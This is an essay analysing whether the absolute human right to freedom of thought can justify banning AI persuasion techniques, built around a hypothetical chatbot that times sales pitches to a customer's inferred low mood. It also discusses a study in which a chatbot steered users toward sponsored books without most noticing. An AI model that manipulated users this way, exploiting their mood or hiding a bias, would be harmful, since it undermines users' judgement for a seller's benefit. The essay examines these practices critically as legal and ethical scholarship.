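# Banning AI influence techniques to protect freedom of thought, without proof that they work

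## What is proposed, and the terms it uses

Freedom of thought is a human right. International law treats its inner part, what goes on inside a person's head, as absolute, which means that no public interest can justify a government overriding it. Some human rights lawyers argue that this right gives governments grounds to prohibit some of the ways AI systems influence people, especially persuasion tailored to an individual. They want governments to act before anyone has shown that these methods work or harm anyone. The alternative is to wait for evidence of an effect and then regulate that effect.

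Late one evening, a customer might ask an online clothing shop's chatbot about winter coats. Her messages are short, and she mentions an awful week. The software infers that she is low and picks that moment to tell her that the coat would cheer her up and is 15 percent off until midnight. Nobody, including the shop, knows whether pitches timed like this sell more coats than pitches made at any other moment.

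The lawyers object to the shop's method, not to the coat. An influence technique is a method of changing what people think, feel or do, described by how it works rather than by its message. Here the technique is timing a pitch to a customer's inferred low mood, which a charity or a political party could also do.

A regulator who wants to stop the shop could try to prove efficacy, harm or interference. Efficacy means that the technique produces the change the shop wants. Harm is damage that follows from the influence, such as a debt the customer can't pay. Interference is an act that intrudes on what a right protects, in this case the customer's mind.

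Whether a technique works, whether it harms anyone and whether it interferes with anyone are separate questions. Timed pitches might sell a lot more coats to people who are glad to have them, in which case the technique works and harms nobody. They might also sell no more coats on average, because customers in a low mood log off in irritation as often as they buy, and still leave a few buyers in debt. If a customer ignores the pitch and goes to bed, it has neither worked nor harmed her, but the shop still read her mood and aimed at it. Whether that counts as interference is probably the most contested point in the argument.

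There is some evidence that chatbots can sell, though it doesn't concern mood. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a vendor's trial of its own sales chatbot on 100 websites, in which the chatbot raised revenue per visitor by 10 percent compared with no chatbot. It greeted people 25 seconds after they opened a product page, whatever state they were in. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people chose an e-book from a catalogue in which a random fifth of the titles counted as sponsored. With a search page that moved sponsored titles towards the top, 22.4 percent of people chose one. With a chatbot told to push those titles, 61.2 percent did, and only about a fifth of that group noticed any bias.

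But the people who had talked to the chatbot were not significantly more likely to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead. So the technique worked very well for a sponsor who wanted people to pick its book, but had no measurable effect for a shop that wanted people to value their purchases more. Efficacy depends on whose aim you measure against, which is one reason proving it can be harder than it sounds.

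The real allegation closest to the coat shop example concerns Meta. In a letter to the company, the US senator Chuck Grassley relayed claims by Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former Facebook executive. She alleges that Meta could tell when a teenage girl had taken down a selfie or used words that suggested depression, and that it told advertisers so they could sell her beauty products or weight-loss supplements. When the Senate Judiciary Committee (2025) put written questions to her about this "emotional targeting", Wynn-Williams began by saying that advertising brings in about 99 percent of Meta's revenue. Meta points to a 2017 statement that it offers no tools for targeting people by emotional state. Even if the allegation is true, we don't know from it whether the ads sold more than they would have if the girls had seen them when they felt good.

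### How personalised persuasion works

Personalised persuasion is persuasion adapted to one person using data or inferences about that person's traits, mood or beliefs. Current systems do this in a loop of collecting data, inferring something about the person, producing a message to suit, and using the response to adjust what comes next. *The Persuasion Pipeline* (Kopp, 2026) describes a longer version with six layers. Kopp wrote it for the Center for Digital Democracy, a group that campaigns for tighter rules on marketing to children, so it is best read as an advocate's account of the industry.

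ChatGPT's ads are one example of where the data comes from. OpenAI began testing them in February 2026, and by October more than 100,000 advertisers had used them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. According to its help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the system can pick ads using the current conversation and the user's general location and language. If the user has personalisation switched on, it can also use past chats, stored memories and the ads they have clicked or hidden. Advertisers see only totals such as views and clicks.

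Inference comes next. Some systems build a lasting profile of a person. Kopp reports that others classify someone on the spot, act on the classification and then delete it, which leaves no record for privacy law to govern. Kopp also argues that when the ad systems of Meta or Google choose who sees which ad, and in what format, they in effect estimate how susceptible each person is to each approach, whatever the companies call it. This is fair up to a point, but predicting that someone will click on an ad is far from finding that she is vulnerable, because she may click on an ad for a coat simply because she wants one.

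Companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support, could make the inference much easier because their users volunteer how they feel. Kopp warns that these disclosures can become signals for advertising, and counts seven of nine large companies as "confirmed or likely" to place ads in AI chats or to use chats to target ads elsewhere. That count includes companies judged only likely to do so, and most of the products it covers are general assistants. The warning about companions is mainly about what the data would allow.

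Next, the system chooses or writes a message. Older ad systems chose among finished adverts, whereas a language model can write a new one for each person. *ChatGPT Ads Move Beyond Banners to Conversation* (Choi, 2026), a Korean news report, describes a feature that OpenAI is introducing to adjust an ad's wording to the conversation around it. OpenAI is also testing Sponsored Agents, which it announced in *Reimagining advertising with AI* in September 2026. With these, a user who clicks on an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors.

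The most detailed public account of the last step, feedback, is *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, by Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues at Meta (2025). Facebook advertisers often run several wordings of one ad with the same picture and target audience. The researchers paired up these wordings, marked the one with more clicks per view as the better of each pair, and trained a scoring model on the pairs. They then had a language model write ad text, scored each attempt, and adjusted the language model towards higher scores, with penalties for drifting too far from the original model and for writing text that was too long. In a ten-week trial with about 35,000 advertisers, those who received this model got click-through rates 6.7 percent higher than those who received a model that only imitated curated ads.

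That loop learns which wordings get clicks from people in general, with no information about any one reader's situation. The coat shop's loop would have to work on a single person within a single conversation. Kopp describes conversational systems as moving in that direction, monitoring users for hesitation or emotion and changing their approach in response.

As OpenAI describes them, ChatGPT's ads differ from the coat shop's chatbot in important ways. The company says that ads are clearly labeled and separate from the answers, that advertisers cannot alter the answers, and that no ads run near conversations about mental health. Its list of signals doesn't include mood, but it does include the conversation's "context and intent", which could cover a lot. A filter that works by topic might well miss the customer in the example, because she is talking about coats.

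Prohibiting mood timing is also difficult because advertisers increasingly set a goal and leave the rest to the software. On ChatGPT they can choose to optimise for purchases and other "conversions", according to OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*. By August 2026 most campaigns bid on clicks or outcomes, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Kopp points out that such a system can steer ads towards teenagers without data on anyone's age, since it follows whatever predicts a response. The same could presumably happen with mood. If short messages late at night predict sales, the software will steer offers towards the people who send them, even if nobody at the shop decided to target sad people.

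### Alegre's proposal

Susie Alegre, a human rights lawyer, argued for prohibition in *Regulating around freedom in the forum internum* (2021), an article addressed mainly to the European Union as it worked out how to regulate AI. She wants the law to ban some practices outright because of what they do to thought. The ban would apply to every user in every sphere, so a method too invasive for an election campaign would also be too invasive for selling coats. No one would weigh the interference against its benefits.

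The Latin in her title comes from human rights law. The forum internum is the inner realm of thought, conscience and belief, which the law protects without exception. The forum externum is the expression of thought and belief, which the law may limit for stated reasons. For example, a man can believe what he likes about his neighbour, but if he prints it, the neighbour may be able to sue.

Most rights, including privacy and expression, can be limited. If a government cites an epidemic to justify access to medical records, a court will ask whether the measure has a basis in law and whether it is necessary and proportionate. When a right is absolute, any interference is a violation, whatever the government's reasons. The protection it offers therefore depends on what counts as interference. A very narrow definition would leave the right absolute but nearly empty, while one that included any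 attempt to change someone's mind would outlaw advertising and most conversation.

This explains why Alegre doesn't want to leave the matter to privacy and data protection law, even though it already covers much of the data involved. Under that law, a company can argue its way through a balancing test. Alegre also expected companies to learn to personalise without personal data. Kopp, writing five years later, describes systems that do roughly this. They act on patterns learned from millions of other people and may store nothing about the person using them.

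Human rights treaties bind states, so they apply to the coat shop indirectly. Alegre relies on what lawyers call a positive obligation, a state's duty to protect people's rights against others, including companies, as well as not violating them itself. On her account, a government that lets shops interfere with their customers' minds is failing in that duty.

She wants to protect what can be called mental autonomy, a person's ability to form and revise thoughts through their own mental processes. Her candidates for prohibition, which are not a final list, include tailoring messages to a personality profile, using AI to infer emotions from personal data, and subliminal techniques. Her wording is often careful (profile-based targeting "may" interfere with the right), and she leaves policymakers to draw the line between permissible persuasion and manipulation. Manipulation is roughly influence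 that works by evading or exploiting a person's judgement, though its exact definition is disputed. The coat shop looks like a strong candidate because it infers an emotion and then tries to use it against the customer's better judgement.

The words "or tries to" are the least settled part of the proposal. Alegre would prohibit practices because of their impact on how people think, which seems to require proof of an impact. Yet she also cites with approval the bans on subliminal advertising, which governments adopted without asking whether it worked. On the stricter reading, a regulator would need evidence that the shop's pitch affected the customer's thinking, though not that she bought anything. On the looser one, the regulator would only need to show that the shop built its pitch to get around her judgement.

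### Technique bans and effects-based rules

A technique ban prohibits a way of influencing people without requiring proof of effect or harm. An effects-based rule applies only where an effect or harm has occurred or is shown to be likely. For the coat shop, a technique ban might forbid sellers from inferring a customer's emotional state and timing an offer to it. An effects-based rule might forbid sellers from timing an offer to a customer's emotional state where this is likely to cause significant financial loss.

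An inspector would need different evidence under each rule. Under the technique ban, she would examine how the chatbot operates by asking for its instructions, the signals it receives and the records of when it makes offers. She would not need to know how many coats the shop sold. Under the effects-based rule, she would need sales figures and some way to compare customers who got timed pitches with customers who didn't, which in practice means an experiment or something close to one. The shop holds the data for that experiment, but it has little reason to run one if a bad result could lead to enforcement against it.

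The drawback of this convenience is that the technique ban also covers cases where nothing went wrong. It would apply to the shop even if its timing had no effect, and even if customers who were feeling low were happier with their coats than anyone else. Supporters of the ban have to explain why that is acceptable. One possible explanation is the precautionary principle, which Alegre invokes. Under this principle, plausible but uncertain grave harm can justify action before the harm is proved. But the principle still allows weighing the benefits and drawbacks of acting, so her stronger claim, that the benefits of a prohibited technique shouldn't count at all, has to rest on the absolute right to freedom of thought.

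## What an absolute right to freedom of thought protects

The main treaty provisions on freedom of thought do not use the word "absolute". Lawyers infer that the right is absolute from the structure of those provisions, and they still disagree about what it covers. Both points matter for Alegre's proposal because she relies on this right to rule out any weighing of an influence technique's benefits.

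### The treaty texts

The right goes back to Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (1948), which gives everyone the right to "freedom of thought, conscience and religion". The Declaration is not a binding treaty, but the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1966, makes the right binding on the states that join it.

Article 18 of the Covenant forbids coercion that would impair anyone's freedom to have or adopt a religion or belief. It lets governments restrict the freedom to "manifest" a religion or belief through worship, teaching and other outward practice, if the restriction is set out in law and necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or other people's rights. A city can therefore reroute a religious procession that blocks the way to a hospital, but the article gives it no ground for restricting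 what the marchers believe. This is the main textual basis for calling the right absolute.

Under Article 4 of the Covenant, governments may not suspend Article 18 even in a public emergency. That alone wouldn't make freedom of thought absolute, since the same rule covers religious practice, which governments may still restrict. Like Article 18, Article 9 of the European Convention on Human Rights (1950) allows limits only on manifesting religion or beliefs. Its protection is weaker in one respect, because the Convention doesn't list Article 9 among the rights that governments can never suspend in an emergency. O'Callaghan, Cronin and colleagues (2023), in *The right to freedom of thought*, report that the drafting records support reading the right as absolute and that this is now the dominant view among scholars.

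The clearest official statement is *General comment No. 22* (1993) by the UN Human Rights Committee, the expert group that monitors the Covenant and issues authoritative interpretations of it. The Committee wrote that Article 18 covers thought "on all matters", that it permits no "limitations whatsoever" on freedom of thought, and that nobody can be compelled to reveal their thoughts. It also extended the ban on coercion to policies with the same "intention or effect" as threats and punishments. The "or" might help Alegre, since it suggests that an intention to coerce could be enough without proof of an effect. But the Committee was discussing pressure on people over their religion or beliefs, and its examples, such as cutting off access to medical care or jobs, are far harsher than a sales pitch.

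Article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights, the main human rights treaty in Latin America, instead protects thought and expression together in a single right to "freedom of thought and expression". States may not censor people in advance but may hold them liable afterwards for what they say, and the Inter-American Court of Human Rights has repeatedly held that freedom of expression is not an absolute right. The article does not exempt thought from those limits, so freedom of thought appears not to be absolute there either. The legal scholars Colnago and Shiner note that the article gives thought no explicit value beyond its contribution to expression. A lawyer who wanted Alegre's ban in Brazil or Mexico would do better to rely on the Covenant, which both countries have joined.

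The first drafts of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights left out freedom of thought, and a later Lebanese amendment removed it again, as Yildirim-Vranckaert (2024) recounts in *The Right to Construct Yourself and Your Identity*. The Soviet delegate objected that science deserved the same protection as religion. René Cassin of France agreed, and called freedom of thought "the basis and the origin of all other rights". The drafters had just lived through Nazi propaganda and forced confessions, and those were the dangers they had in mind.

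During the drafting of the Covenant, some delegates argued that "coercion" should not cover moral or intellectual persuasion but could cover subtler pressure, including improper inducements. A discount that a shop times to a customer's low mood could be either persuasion or an improper inducement. The drafters never had to decide such a case, and they never defined "thought".

### Shaheed's four attributes

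For decades hardly anyone at the UN tried to fill that gap. In October 2021 Ahmed Shaheed, an independent expert who was then the UN's Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, submitted *Freedom of thought* (Shaheed, 2021; UN document A/76/380) to the General Assembly. The report was the first attempt within the UN system to set out comprehensively what the right contains. After 18 consultations and 68 written submissions, Shaheed proposed that the right has four attributes, some of which have much firmer legal support than others.

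One is the freedom not to reveal one's thoughts, which the Human Rights Committee stated in 1993. It fits the coat shop case poorly, because the shop guessed the customer's mood from her short messages and didn't compel her to reveal anything. Whether a guess can count as forced disclosure is an open question.

The right also protects people from punishment for their thoughts, including desires, fantasies and intentions they never act on. Shaheed describes this protection as widely accepted and applies it even when the authorities guess wrong about what someone thinks.

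Personalised persuasion falls mainly under a third attribute, protection from "impermissible alteration" of thought. Shaheed divides such alteration into coercion, direct modification of the brain without consent, and manipulation, which he describes as engaging and controlling a person's psychological processes. He offers factors for recognising manipulation, such as consent and concealment. But support for including manipulation comes mostly from legal scholars and the people he consulted. He cites no international court ruling that an advertiser or software company violated this right by manipulating someone's thoughts.

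The strongest official support he cites concerns children. In 2021 the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child called on governments to outlaw digital practices that manipulate children's thinking or intrude on it, including automated systems that can influence how children feel or behave. This is close to what Alegre wants, but it covers only children and leaves governments to define the practices.

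Shaheed's remaining attribute of freedom of thought is an enabling environment, which might include good schools and access to information. He writes that it is uncertain what this would require. Some of the people he consulted warned that a government could use a duty to provide this environment as an excuse to control what its citizens read.

Shaheed acknowledges that there is little law on this. International law does not define "thought", and the Human Rights Committee had not considered freedom of thought when people complained of violations, with one possible exception. That possible exception was a South Korean case about a prisoner whom the authorities had pressed to renounce his political beliefs. In two other cases, the Committee found a violation of freedom of expression and decided that it did not need to consider freedom of thought.

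The European Court of Human Rights has also avoided ruling on the right. Shaheed's example is *Riera Blume and Others v Spain*, in which the police handed suspected members of a sect to their families, who held them in a hotel for "deprogramming", a direct attempt to change their beliefs. The court found a violation of the right to liberty and considered it unnecessary to examine freedom of thought, conscience and religion separately.

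Pin points out in *Freedom of Thought and Conscience and the Challenges of AI* that judges praise freedom of thought mostly in passing remarks that decide no case. One scholar told Shaheed that it was "the only human right without any real application". Spain's Constitutional Court is a partial exception. According to Shaheed, it ruled that political microtargeting threatened "ideological freedom", a constitutional principle that scholars interpret as combining freedom of thought and freedom of opinion.

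*Think Again* (2025), a policy brief on AI from the human rights office of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (ODIHR), uses the four attributes from Shaheed's 2021 report. ODIHR warns that if lawyers picture thought only as something sealed inside the mind, they may forget that thinking is an activity, which people carry out by talking, reading and looking things up. ODIHR also asks when an intrusion on the mind warrants absolute protection and when the ordinary, qualified protection of privacy would be enough. It lists criteria that scholars have proposed but doesn't choose among them.

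Shaheed hoped that the UN would settle such questions, perhaps in a new general comment. O'Callaghan and colleagues doubted there was any appetite for one, and so far they seem to have been right. The Human Rights Committee chose freedom of association for its next general comment and had finished a first reading by March 2026, according to UN Geneva (2026). It published the draft in April and took comments until the end of June, as ODIHR's *Note on the Draft CCPR General Comment No. 38 on Article 22* (2026) records. There is no public sign that the Committee has begun a general comment on freedom of thought.

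### What counts as a thought

The more of mental life the right covers, the harder it is to keep absolute. If moods count as thoughts, the coat shop's pitch acts on something the right protects, but so does a sad song, a friend's nagging or a government film about what smoking does to the lungs. If the right were qualified, a judge could call the film an interference and still allow it because it saves lives. Under an absolute right, she has to either ban the film or find that it never interfered with anyone's thoughts, and she will almost certainly do the latter. So a broad definition of thought tends to push courts towards a narrow definition of interference.

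Courts already do something like this with torture and inhuman treatment. The prohibition is absolute, but the European Court of Human Rights applies it only to ill-treatment that reaches a minimum level of severity. A similar threshold for thought would keep the right absolute and would probably exclude the coat shop and much other online advertising. Courts may prefer to avoid the whole problem. Yildirim-Vranckaert suggests that the right stays theoretical because it is too vague and too strong to guide anyone in practical cases.

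McCarthy-Jones (2019), in *The Autonomous Mind*, defends one of the broadest readings. He thinks the right exists to secure mental autonomy, so lawyers should begin with the mental processes that make autonomy possible. Following the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, he identifies these as control over one's attention and control over one's deliberate thought, which includes stepping back from an impulse to ask whether it fits one's values. On this view, the shop might interfere with the customer's thinking if it set the midnight deadline to stop her from asking whether she really wanted a coat. McCarthy-Jones suggests that companies and governments could violate the right when they encourage people to use quick rules of thumb instead of slower reasoning.

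McCarthy-Jones also wants diaries and internet searches to count as thoughts. He draws on the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who argued that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they rely on it constantly, can consult it easily and automatically accept what they find in it. He argues that searching the web now meets these conditions for much of the population. It seems doubtful that it meets the last one, since people often reject search results.

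Police with a warrant can read a murder suspect's search history today because privacy is a qualified right. If searches counted as thoughts, and thoughts had absolute protection, no warrant could authorize this. Shaheed noticed this problem and pointed out that the right to privacy already gives such records some protection.

Alegre's reading is also broad. Shaheed lists her among those whose submissions dealt with thinking outside the head. Her proposal to prohibit inferring emotions also makes sense under this right only if emotions count as thoughts, or at least as part of them.

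Nita Farahany, an American legal scholar, told Shaheed that "thought" covers only products of the mind with "rich" or "substantive" content, and not emotions, inclinations or preferences. It is much easier to imagine courts giving absolute protection to this smaller category. But the definition would give the coat shop's customer very little protection, because her low mood is an emotion and her wish for a coat is a preference. A chatbot that changed someone's political convictions would still be acting on thought in Farahany's sense. Her definition could therefore support a ban on some political persuasion while leaving most selling to consumer law. Alegre wants one rule for every sphere, so she could not accept that split.

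Critics of Farahany's distinction reply that emotions are part of thinking, because they make a person more likely to think one thing than another. The coat shop illustrates this, since the customer's mood is useful to the shop only because it might change how she thinks about the coat. The few hints from the European Court of Human Rights don't fit the narrow definition either. According to Shaheed, the court has indicated that thoughts could include an intention to vote for a party and the choice of a child's name, and choosing a name looks a lot like having a preference.

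The legal scholars Sjors Ligthart and Naomi van de Pol offer a possible middle course in criteria that ODIHR lists. They would sort interferences by how severe the mental effects are, whether the method undermines or bypasses a person's control over her thoughts, how vulnerable she is, and the context. People would have absolute protection from the worst interferences, and the rest would fall under the right to privacy.

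This approach differs from the balancing that an absolute right is supposed to prevent, because a judge would weigh how bad the intrusion was for the person without asking how useful it was to anyone else. It is probably the most workable of these approaches, but it is awkward for Alegre because a judge can't assess the severity of mental effects without some evidence of them. Alegre would have to rely on the other criteria, especially the method.

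### Whether the right adds anything to existing ones

O'Callaghan and colleagues suggest two reasons why lawyers have neglected freedom of thought. First, lawyers see it as more symbolic than practical, partly because it is so hard to know when someone has violated it. Second, existing rights already seem to offer the same protection. A prisoner whose interrogators cause him severe mental harm can rely on the prohibition of torture, and a suspect who confesses under pressure can rely on the right to a fair trial. If a company mines someone's messages for signs of sadness, she can complain that it violated her privacy. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also contains a right to mental integrity, although courts have developed it very little. O'Callaghan and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who is sceptical that freedom of thought adds much to traditional ideas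 of personal autonomy and liberty.

Alegre prefers the right to freedom of thought over privacy law because it is absolute, which is the clearest advantage it could add. But nobody has settled what the right covers, which makes it hard to rely on for absolute protection. It could also restrict other people's speech, because an absolute right should always prevail when it conflicts with a qualified one such as free speech.

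Despite these doubts, O'Callaghan and colleagues want lawyers to develop the right. They call absolute rights powerful but potentially "blunt instruments", and suggest using this one more modestly, to help interpret vague laws. The EU's Digital Services Act, for example, forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that materially distort users' ability to make free and informed decisions, but it is hard to say which designs that covers. A detailed account of which influences on thought are impermissible could help courts decide, and they could use it without first agreeing that the right can never be balanced against other interests.

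Much of this literature comes from a small circle of people. Alegre and Farahany both made submissions to Shaheed. Shaheed and McCarthy-Jones commented on ODIHR's brief, and McCarthy-Jones is one of O'Callaghan's co-authors. Agreement among them is therefore weaker evidence of a legal consensus than the number of publications suggests.

### How the right reaches companies

Shaheed reports an allegation from Kenya that finance apps mined their users' phone data to predict when they would be most vulnerable to predatory credit offers. The Covenant binds only states, so a borrower who thought an app had exploited her this way would have to argue that Kenya had failed to protect her from the company.

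Her argument would rest on a positive obligation, which UN treaty bodies recognise for human rights in general. The drafting history gives some support for applying this obligation to the mind. According to Yildirim-Vranckaert, the drafters agreed that the neighbouring right to hold opinions protected against interference by private parties as well as governments. Manfred Nowak, who wrote a commentary on the Covenant, holds that freedom of thought likewise requires states to prevent private parties from indoctrinating or manipulating people.

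Writers disagree widely about how states should protect freedom of thought. Colnago and Shiner propose preventive laws requiring companies to design technologies with less potential to infringe on thought. Loukis Loucaides, a former judge of the European Court of Human Rights, has suggested that states could meet their duty by prohibiting indoctrination, propaganda and the spread of false information. A government with those powers could easily become a greater threat to free thought than any retailer.

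Alegre's argument also has a gap, because an absolute right doesn't automatically oblige a state to prohibit a company's technique outright. A government can control its own conduct but can't guarantee that no company will ever interfere with anyone's thoughts, so positive obligations are usually duties to take reasonable measures. Even under the prohibition of torture, European judges ask whether the authorities took reasonable steps to protect people from private violence, and don't require them to have prevented all of it. Yildirim-Vranckaert describes the positive duty under Article 9 as a matter of balancing the individual against the community, although states may have almost no leeway where thought is at stake.

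A government might say, for instance, that it had done enough by requiring the coat shop to tell customers when it times an offer to their mood. Shaheed's recommendations would allow that. He asks states to adopt or update safeguards and companies to examine whether their products might violate freedom of thought, but he doesn't call for a ban on any particular influence technique. He also reports a warning from experts that hasty laws against every alteration of thought might hinder legitimate persuasion and medical research. O'Callaghan and colleagues point out that his advice to companies is weak because it rests on UN principles that nobody can enforce.

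Alegre could reply that disclosing a violation doesn't make it acceptable. If timing a pitch to someone's low mood interferes with their thoughts, then a government that allows it as long as it is labelled is allowing shops to violate an absolute right. This is a strong reply unless the practice is only persuasion, in which case it has no force.

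## Where persuasion ends and interference with the mind begins

Shaheed found that some delegates wanted to exempt moral and intellectual persuasion from the Covenant's ban on coercion. He found a similar attitude among the drafters of the Universal Declaration, who accepted that people can't avoid influencing each other. His own examples of everyday influence include parents who coax their children into eating healthily, companies that use glossy adverts, and governments that steer people towards organ donation.

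So Alegre needs a boundary between persuasion and interference, and a fairly exact one, because an absolute right leaves no room for balancing afterwards.

### Coercion, modification and manipulation

Shaheed divides impermissible alteration of thought into coercion, brain modification and manipulation. Coercion usually means force, or a threat that compels someone to act against their will, as when an employer threatens to sack an atheist who won't convert. Brain modification can involve drugs or electrical stimulation, and the victim doesn't have to notice it.

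The coat shop makes no threats and doesn't touch the customer's brain, so a lawyer would have to call its pitch manipulation, and the same is true of nearly all AI persuasion. This is a problem for Alegre, because manipulation is where the law gives her the least support. McCarthy-Jones calls the right not to have one's thoughts manipulated "settled law in many countries", but he relies on American cases about what governments may do. In one of them, *Stanley v. Georgia*, the Supreme Court held that a state could not forbid a man to keep an obscene film at home, since that would amount to controlling his thoughts. The ruling did not set a rule about sales techniques. Ligthart (2025), in *Enslaving Minds*, complains that scholars who assert a right against manipulation don't explain where they got it. The legal commentaries they cite usually use the words "influence" or "interference", qualified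 as impermissible, instead.

Shaheed suggests four factors for judging whether a practice manipulates someone, and adds that there may be others. One is consent, which can be tacit but has to be free and informed. The coat shop's customer chose to chat with the shop, but she never agreed to let it read her mood. Another is concealment, which depends on whether a reasonable person would be aware of the intended influence. Any reasonable person knows that a shop's chatbot is there to sell coats, but very few would guess that it waits for them to feel low.

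The third factor is unequal power, and whether the stronger party uses it to push one story to the exclusion of others. The shop knows more about the customer than she knows about the shop, but she can close the page and buy her coat elsewhere. The last factor is harm, which the people who advised Shaheed disagreed about. Some use intended or actual harm to distinguish manipulation from acceptable influence. Others think harm makes manipulation worse but isn't needed to establish it. In their view, an influence that undermines someone's rational decision-making may violate freedom of thought even if nearly everyone considers the result good.

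Alegre needs the second view, on which manipulation requires neither harm nor an intention to harm. If manipulation required actual harm, her ban on techniques would become a rule about effects. Requiring only an intention to harm would help her a little, because a regulator could look for evidence of it in a company's documents, but the rule would not cover the coat shop, which only intends to sell a coat.

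Shaheed leaves the disagreement open, suggesting that the weight of each factor could change with the case. A court might, on his view, require harm before finding that a parent had manipulated a child, but look mainly at unequal power when software filters what children see online. That seems sensible for a judge deciding a past dispute, but it would be much less useful to a company trying to work out in advance what it may build.

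### Four accounts of manipulation

Philosophers' definitions of manipulation might provide a basis for the factors. Many start from the idea that manipulation gets around a person's reason. Faraoni (2023), in *Persuasive Technology and computational manipulation*, quotes several definitions of this type, including T. M. Wilkinson's, on which manipulation "bypasses or subverts the target's rational capacities". This idea explains why an argument is acceptable and a drug in someone's coffee isn't. *The Right to Mental Autonomy* contains a very demanding version, on which people have a right to form their attitudes in light of reasons. Advertising that gives no reasons, such as most perfume adverts, would then interfere with the mind, as would non-consensual brain surgery, although presumably to a very different degree.

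But some manipulators rely on their victim's ability to reason. Suppose a man selling burglar alarms shows an anxious widower six true reports of break-ins nearby and leaves out that burglary in the town has halved. The widower draws a sensible conclusion from what he has seen. Barristers also select evidence in every closing speech, so selection alone doesn't seem enough to show that the salesman subverted his reasoning.

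Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum focus on concealment instead. They define online manipulation as the use of information technology to impose hidden influences on people by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how they decide. According to Ligthart, they treat concealment as the only necessary condition of manipulation. The American legal scholar Helen Norton takes a similar approach, as Cheong explains in *Manipulative Technologies, Privacy, and Free Speech Values*. For Norton, persuasion appeals openly to someone's judgement, coercion is blunt enough for the victim to recognise, deception involves false claims about checkable facts, and manipulation works without the listener being aware of it.

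But people often manipulate each other openly. A mother tells her adult son to go to a party, saying she is used to spending her birthday alone, and he stays home even though he knows what she is doing. There are also many hidden influences that hardly anyone would call a human rights violation, such as a supermarket piping the smell of bread to its entrance. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Ligthart quotes, warns that a legal right against manipulation could easily cover too much.

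A third account defines manipulation as exploiting someone's weakness. It fits the coat shop well, and also the mother who plays on her son's guilt. It fits less well when a manipulator relies on a strength. A nurse who wants Saturday off might tell her most conscientious colleague that the patients will suffer if nobody covers the shift. Conscientiousness is a virtue, and she has used it against her colleague. A defender of this account could call it a vulnerability in this situation, but then almost any trait might be one. The philosopher Joel Feinberg thought nearly every trait was exploitable, including passing states such as joy and grief.

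Michael Klenk, a philosopher at Delft, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. He thinks manipulators are careless about reasons, in that they choose a method because it works and don't care whether it helps the other person see good reasons for doing what they want. The alarm salesman, the mother and the nurse all fit this description, but so does a man who hugs a crying friend because hugs work to change how she feels. Klenk can accept that the hug is manipulation if some manipulation is harmless or even kind, but an absolute right against manipulation would then forbid it.

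Klenk's account is still probably the most useful of the four for software, because a company's engineers usually write down what they trained a system to achieve, while it is hard to prove what a salesman cared about. Meta's researchers, for example, trained their ad-writing model to favour wordings that got more clicks, and gave it no reward for offering readers good reasons to buy. On Klenk's account that looks like manipulation, and so does most of the automated advertising industry. Some campaigners would accept this conclusion, but a court would probably reject it if asked to treat all such advertising as a violation of an absolute right.

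### Direct and indirect routes into the mind

The legal scholars Jan Christoph Bublitz and Reinhard Merkel distinguish influences by how they reach the mind. Bublitz develops this distinction in *Why Means Matter*, which defines indirect interventions as stimuli that people perceive through their senses, such as speech, pictures and music. Direct interventions, such as drugs and electrodes, reach the brain by other routes. The difference matters because people have some control over what they perceive. They can doubt it, walk away from it or argue against it, but they can't use argument to resist a drug.

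Douglas and Forsberg (2021), in *Three Rationales for a Legal Right to Mental Integrity*, illustrate why the means of influence might matter. Someone who makes you retch by spiking your drink violates your right to bodily integrity, but someone who does it by telling you a disgusting story doesn't. Douglas and Forsberg suspect that the mind is similar, and doubt that a persuasive argument infringes anyone's mental integrity, even if it has a large effect on the listener without their consent.

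They also imagine a barista who thinks a regular customer looks sad and slips a mild antidepressant into his coffee. His mood lifts for a few hours. This seems worse to them than secretly giving a wheezy customer a mild asthma drug, although the two drugs intrude on the body to about the same degree. They suggest that the extra wrong is the interference with his mind. If they are right, interference can be wrong without doing any harm, which is what Alegre needs. But the example depends on a drug, since nobody would object if the barista had cheered the customer up with a joke.

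Chatbots influence people only through what they see and hear. If only direct interventions, which bypass the senses, interfered with thought, the boundary would be very clear and AI persuasion would be permitted. But Bublitz and Merkel don't limit interference to direct interventions. Douglas and Forsberg report that Bublitz and Merkel's examples of mental interference include a restaurant that spikes drinks to make people hungrier and an online shop that uses subliminal images.

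Thomas Douglas goes further in a later book, *Protecting Minds* (2026). He defends a right against some actions that change people's mental states through processes insensitive to the relevant reasons. Secret drugging is the obvious violation, but he also includes some psychological methods, such as subliminal images and the loot boxes in computer games, which keep people playing by giving out random prizes. Such a right fits AI persuasion better than a rule about drugs and electrodes does. But it brings back the problem of deciding which ordinary influences are insensitive to reasons, and Douglas claims only that some of them violate the right.

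In *Mental Privacy, Cognitive Liberty, and Hog-tying*, Crutchfield doubts that any line separates persuasion from interference with the mind. He argues that the new devices people worry about don't differ in any relevant way from everyday intrusions on our minds, and that strong protection for one person's mind would restrict what everyone else can do with theirs.

Ligthart (2025) gives a different answer in *The right to mental integrity in the age of neurotechnology*. He would have the right cover any significant mental interference, and consider how direct or harmful the interference was when deciding whether it could be justified. This works for a qualified right, but an absolute right allows no justification, so any relevant facts about directness or harm have to be part of the definition of interference.

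### Exploitation instead of manipulation

Ligthart thinks manipulation is the wrong concept for an absolute right, because philosophers generally regard manipulation as wrong but sometimes justified. A police negotiator who uses flattery to talk a man down from a ledge may well be manipulating him, and she is right to do it. An absolute right allows no exceptions, so either she violates the man's human rights or the right must prohibit something narrower than manipulation.

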